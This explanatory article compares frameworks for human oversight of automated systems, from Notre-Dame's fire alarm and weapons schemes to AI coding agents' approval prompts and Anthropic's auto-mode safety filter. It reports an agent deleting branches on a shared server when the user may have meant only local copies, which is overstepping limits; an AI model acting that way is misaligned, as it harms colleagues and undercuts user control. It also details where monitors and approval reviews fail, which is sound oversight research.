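For this reason the account adds five places where an arrangement can fail: the AI, the process, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside circumstances such as laws. Several of these failed during the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019, although the alarm didn't use AI. The system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location, which was a failure of the interface. The employee on duty was on his third day and had no supervisor with him. He phoned a guard, who had to climb for six minutes to check the attic and went to the wrong one, in the building next door. The employee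 then called his manager instead of the fire brigade and couldn't reach him at first. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade.

Chiodo and colleagues also blame the French practice of preventing false callouts by not connecting alarms directly to the fire brigade. The guard was there to correct the machine's errors, and his check would have taken six minutes even if he had gone straight to the right attic.

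At the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, the human check may have failed for a different reason. Police alleged that two men had brought guns into the stadium past AI scanners, which flag people for a search by hand. Early reports suggested human error. Chiodo and colleagues think the scanner may have produced so many false alarms that tired searchers stopped taking its alerts seriously. If so, the remedy would be a more accurate scanner or more staff, and reprimanding the searchers would achieve little.

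### Gates, switches and people who are both

Baum and Laux call a person "constitutive" if no decision takes effect without that person, and "corrective" if the person can change a decision that would otherwise go ahead.

The two accounts differ on how to classify a clerk who can sign a refusal or leave it unsigned but can't grant the claim. Baum and Laux place her in the loop. The formal account classifies her role as trivial monitoring, which Chiodo and colleagues equate with being on the loop. Baum and Laux's description is useful for establishing what happens if the clerk is absent, and the formal one for establishing whether a claimant can gain anything by persuading her.

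The formal account seems less convincing on Uber's test car, which it also classes as trivial monitoring. Rafaela Vasquez could have steered around Elaine Herzberg, which would have changed the result rather than just halting the process. The label fits only if the process is the software's driving, which ends when a person takes the wheel.

Only someone who steps in before a decision takes effect can correct that decision, although Baum and Laux also count periodic reviews and adjustable limits as correction. The speed of the review doesn't matter. If an office holds a week's decisions until someone has checked them, that person can still correct each one. Someone who reads the log an hour after the letters have gone out can improve only later decisions.

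One person can have both roles, each for a different decision. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car can't set or change its destination without the driver, so the driver is constitutive for that decision. The same driver is corrective for the driving itself, because the car steers and finds its way around traffic unless the driver takes over.

The distinction between constitutive and corrective roles is harder to apply to a benefits clerk who signs refusals and can also have the software paused, because both powers concern the same refusals. Suppose she signs 40 refusals on Monday. On Tuesday she notices that the software rejects nearly everyone with two employers, so she has it paused. Her role was constitutive for each of the 40 refusals and corrective for the process that recommends them. The distinction still holds, but reporting the fault is awkward for her because she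 has to admit that she signed its results the day before. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent look for such patterns. Where that isn't possible, the software can show her where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

Their definition has a problem if the office has two clerks and either can sign. Every refusal needs a signature, but the office could do without either clerk because the other would sign. Read literally, the definition makes neither of them constitutive for the process. Baum and Laux partly answer this in a footnote that separates a person's role in the whole process from their role in one result, so that each clerk was necessary for the letters they signed. It would be simpler to apply the test to the post of signing clerk instead of to whoever holds it.

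The distinction also leaves out whether the person thinks independently of the system, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate dimension. A judge who reads a risk score can still form a separate view of the defendant. An intensive care doctor who has worked with a warning system for years may have learned to assess patients the way it does, and may share its blind spots even when overriding it. Independence matters most for people who are there to correct errors, because their corrections depend on their own judgement.

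### Four systems under four schemes

The table applies four schemes to the same systems. The two military schemes cover only weapons, so an asterisk marks where the table applies them to other systems by analogy. The air defence system fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The loitering munition hunts for radars, and nobody can recall it. The benefits tool needs a clerk's signature for every refusal. The coding agent is a program that writes and runs software by itself but asks its user before running certain commands.

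| System | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Pentagon directive, 2023 | EU expert group, 2019 | Baum and Laux, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence in automatic mode | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | In the loop if the operator can intervene every time, otherwise on the loop | Corrective, if there is time |
| Loitering munition | Out of the loop | Autonomous | In command | Constitutive for the launch, neither for the choice of radar |
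| Benefits tool with a clerk's signature | In the loop* | Semi-autonomous* | In the loop | Constitutive |
| Coding agent with approval prompts | In the loop when it asks, otherwise on the loop* | Semi-autonomous when it asks, otherwise operator-supervised* | In the loop throughout if the user can interrupt every step | Constitutive when it asks, otherwise corrective |

The schemes disagree about air defence partly because they define "in the loop" differently. The EU's experts count a person who can intervene every time, while the other schemes count only a person whose action the system needs. The schemes also treat short reaction times differently. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon with very limited supervision as out of the loop, which might cover one whose crew has two seconds to react. The Pentagon would still call the same weapon supervised if the operator could end the attack soon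 enough after the first shot. Under Baum and Laux's test, the operator can correct only the shots there is time to stop.

For the loitering munition, the schemes describe different decisions. Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon look at whether a person selects the target, and here the munition does. The EU label "in command" refers to the decision to use the munition at all, so it sounds reassuring even for a weapon that Human Rights Watch wants to ban. Baum and Laux can accommodate both views, because the munition attacks nothing unless the crew launches it, but no person picks the radar it attacks. If the crew studies each flight and redraws the search area for the next one, it also has a corrective role in later attacks.

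All four schemes classify the benefits clerk in roughly the same way, but for different reasons. The Pentagon's approach lets software find and rank possible targets as long as an operator selects the ones to attack. By analogy, when the clerk signs, she selects a claim for refusal. The EU's experts would be satisfied if she could intervene in each case. Baum and Laux classify her this way because the refusal has no effect without her.

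The schemes agree on the user's role when the coding agent stops and asks. When it runs a command without asking, the user can usually interrupt it. The EU's definition counts that user as in the loop, but Baum and Laux classify the role as only corrective. Nobody can interrupt a command that deletes a folder in a few milliseconds, so the user is out of the loop for that deletion.

Baum and Laux's test and the Pentagon's exemption from senior review also differ if the agent has a setting that turns the prompts off. The test depends on how the process runs, so the user stays constitutive for the commands that need approval until someone changes the setting. The exemption depends on how people intend to use a system, so by analogy the agent would lose it as soon as the user planned to turn the prompts off.

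## Approving and supervising AI agents, from 2023

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), these tools let it, for example, run code, call outside software services and message other agents. A person sets a goal, the model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action.

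Auto-GPT, a free program released in March 2023, introduced many people to AI agents. It asked the user to approve each command, but the user could also approve several in advance or let it run without asking.

### People who rate and people who approve

"Human in the loop" already had a separate meaning in machine learning, where it describes people who help train a model. They might label photographs or pick the better of two answers. Engineers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The loop runs from the model's output, through people's ratings, to the next round of training.

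People who rate a model's answers influence what it tends to do, but they are out of the loop for any particular action it takes later. For example, someone who rated answers in January can't stop an agent from deleting a file in June.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the current use of "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents harm; weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning. Their definition covers giving feedback, checking output, making decisions and labelling data. A company that advertises a "human in the loop" could therefore mean someone who approves payments or someone who labelled training images two years ago.

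When a user approves an agent's plan, the developer may also record the approval as a sign that the plan was good and train the next model on it. Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired users will approve plans because the plans read smoothly, and that training will then produce more plans that are easy to skim. They argue that this could happen, but don't show that it has happened in any product.

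### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | The person's power | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Authorise | The agent waits |
| Approval for listed actions only | Authorise those actions; set limits by choosing the list | The agent waits at a listed action and carries out the others |
| Approval of a plan | Authorise the start; set limits on the steps | Work doesn't start, but after approval the steps run without further questions |
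| Monitoring with a stop button | Stop | The agent carries on |
| Periodic review of logs | Review afterwards | The actions stand |

Developers often combine these. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of people who use coding agents, found that oversight begins when they configure the agent and plan the work, and continues as they check the results.

Plan approval is easy to overrate because the person authorises a description of the work, which limits the agent only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

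### Cleaning up old branches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

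Suppose the agent needs approval before each action, and the deletion is its 30th request of the afternoon. The command contains a pattern instead of a list of names, so the developer has to work out which branches it covers. The branches stay if she doesn't answer, but if she clicks "approve" out of habit, she authorises the deletion without knowing what she is deleting. If the request listed the 14 branches and their owners, she could see what she was being asked to approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends such previews, along with checkpoints that let people undo an agent's actions.

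Now suppose she is monitoring the same agent and can press a stop button. The deletion takes a second or two, so she is out of the loop for that command. She can still stop the agent before it deletes anything else, and a colleague may have a copy of the lost work. If she goes to lunch, the agent finishes the task without her.

The second arrangement has few drawbacks for most of an agent's work, because developers keep old versions of their files and can reverse a bad edit. Deleting shared branches is different because it affects other people and may be hard to undo. This is the argument for requiring approval only for listed actions, provided that the list includes deleting shared branches.

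### How often people say yes

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could choose to approve all actions automatically. In a February study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether people interrupted in time to prevent anything. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

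In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons is specifically about preventing damage, though some corrections may have prevented it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, so the breakdown is approximate.

Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. These pauses bring a person into the loop without requiring constant attention, but they don't help when the model is confidently wrong.

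Anthropic also examined nearly a million uses of tools by its business customers' agents. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude, which classified the uses, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

When Claude Code asks for permission, users nearly always give it. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of plans. This may be partly because a plan comes before the work starts and is easier to read than a command, but people can also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

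The 97% doesn't prove that users weren't reading, since most commands are safe.

### The planted command

To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

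Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. A software filter given the same commands blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The filter missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring both the tester and the filter to approve each command would have stopped 943 (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the filter alone.

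The results call for caution, partly because Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product, and used the results to justify a new default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might look harder. Testers who received more than 50 requests may also have differed from the others. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so readers can't calculate from the study whether review helps overall. Even so, ordinary users would have to be several times more alert than these testers to match the filter.

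Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter. But people chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

### Who sees what the filter lets through

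In August 2026 Anthropic made the filter the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The filter is a separate model that checks potentially harmful actions before they run. It doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project. When the filter blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user, or shuts down if it is running where it can't ask anyone.

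Users can still set the rules and stop the agent, but they no longer authorise most commands.

The case for filtering is partly arithmetic. Suppose agents at a company take 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are dangerous. If a filter catches 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, the rate Anthropic found in its employees' use, it blocks about 18 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. A person who reviewed the blocked actions would have 58 to read instead of 10,000, and nearly a third would be dangerous. As people miss fewer targets when targets are common, the review should also be more reliable. (Claude Code doesn't send every blocked action to a person, so its users see even fewer.)

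The objection is that the filter then determines what a person reviews. In this example, two dangerous actions go ahead without review. In Anthropic's earlier test, the filter missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A person could help most in these cases, because the developer knows whether she meant the shared branches, while the filter has to infer it.

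Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't make people safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the filter, and he wants Anthropic's other security claims independently verified. He would rather limit agents by giving them no access to data or tools that could do harm.

The evidence favours the filter over asking a person to approve every action, since a person who approves 97% of requests isn't reliably choosing what to examine either. But someone has to check what the filter allows. Random checks wouldn't find much, because in the example a sample of 100 allowed actions would have about a 2% chance of including a dangerous one. Planting known dangerous commands would be more efficient, and an outside tester would have less reason than the developer to choose commands that are easy to catch.

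Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. This is sensible for careful readers, but Anthropic's own experiment gives little reason to expect that most people will read the changes carefully.

### Eight tutors and a chatbot

Reviewing logs avoids the time pressure of live approval, but people can find it hard to care about the work. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The assistant was a chatbot, not an agent with tools, but the researchers expect such review to become more common as agents spread.

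The tutors found the task manageable but repetitive. They often couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect, partly because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before using them to change the assistant. The tutors also disagreed about what good behaviour was. One noticed treating something as a problem in one chat and seeing it the opposite way in another.

In week 9 the researchers made six changes, including a message channel to students, a page for sharing conversations with other tutors, and a filter for choosing chats by features such as length. They also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page but remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing connection between a reviewer's comments and the system's behaviour.

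The reviewers controlled this filter themselves, so part of the objection to Anthropic's filter doesn't apply. But tutors who pick the most interesting conversations may overlook a dull one with a serious mistake. The study measured how people experienced the work, not how many mistakes they found, and eight tutors are too few to show how common these problems are.

### Tiredness and lost skill

Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" combines two effects. One is fatigue during a session, for which Anthropic's experiment with planted commands provides some evidence. The other is a gradual loss of skill over months or years, which neither that experiment nor the tutor study measured. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that most developers found supervision demanding even when their workload fell. It also suggests that they review requests less closely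 as the number grows, but only as a hypothesis for later research.

Critics might expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise during the task. That difference is real, but people could still adapt. Anthropic's experienced users changed how they supervised agents, though nobody knows whether they became better at it.

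Some of the proposed remedies don't depend on settling this. One is to have the work reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from the result. A developer who wants to finish by five o'clock has more reason to approve the next command than a colleague does. Employers could also track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance.

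### One decision, two hundred steps

Legal rules on human involvement are usually written as if there were one decision to examine, but a long task involves many model outputs, agent decisions and resulting actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between these three.

Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to process a claim. At step 40 the agent discards a payslip as a duplicate, and at step 200 it drafts a refusal because the claimant's income figures are inconsistent. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the refusal is clearly a decision. A clerk who reads the draft and a summary may never learn about the payslip. To consider all the relevant data, as the European regulators expect, she would have to repeat much of the agent's work.

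She could instead approve every step, but at 15 seconds each that would take 50 minutes, possibly longer than handling the claim herself. She might still miss the problem, because "ignore duplicate document" looks harmless on its own. By analogy with the SCHUFA judgment, a court could treat step 40 as a decision in its own right if the refusal drew strongly on it. But that case involved a separate company, and the same argument could apply to dozens of steps.

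It seems more practical to require approval only for certain steps, such as discarding evidence, sending something outside the office or doing anything irreversible. Article 14 of the AI Act leaves room for this because it doesn't prescribe an approval step. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the low refusal rate in its experiment supports it. However, the experiment doesn't show that monitoring works better, because it didn't test people who had only a stop button.

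### The Pentagon's rule for code

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, requires human approval of certain results but not of the steps that produce them. At a minimum, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality", and a change that nobody approves shouldn't go into the software. If an agent takes 300 steps to write such a change, the reviewer still has only one change to consider.

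The instruction treats all AI-generated code as unverified input and requires the same or similar review and security testing as for human-written code. Developers remain fully accountable for the code, so the human's role is both to correct errors and to answer for them. The instruction requires training on common faults in AI-generated code but sets no minimum review time or maximum workload. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research which found that AI produces code faster than people can review it. They also interviewed 18 senior practitioners, one of whom said that AI now generated 22% of the production code at his organisation.

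The approval rule's effect depends heavily on which changes count as critical. The instruction leaves each component of the department to design its own risk-based review, and a change to an ordinary settings file may turn out to affect security. Components can also request exceptions. The rule covers changes to code but not everything an agent does while writing it, so it wouldn't require anyone to approve the deletion of the shared branches.

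The rule is still clearer than most. It specifies what needs approval and who remains responsible, and it implies what happens without a signature. Someone could check compliance by comparing the list of critical changes with the approvals, although the approvals wouldn't show how carefully anyone had read the code.

The department is testing agents on the paperwork that officials use to decide whether new software may run on its networks, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. If agents write those documents, an official who approves the software will need a way to check the documents against the software.
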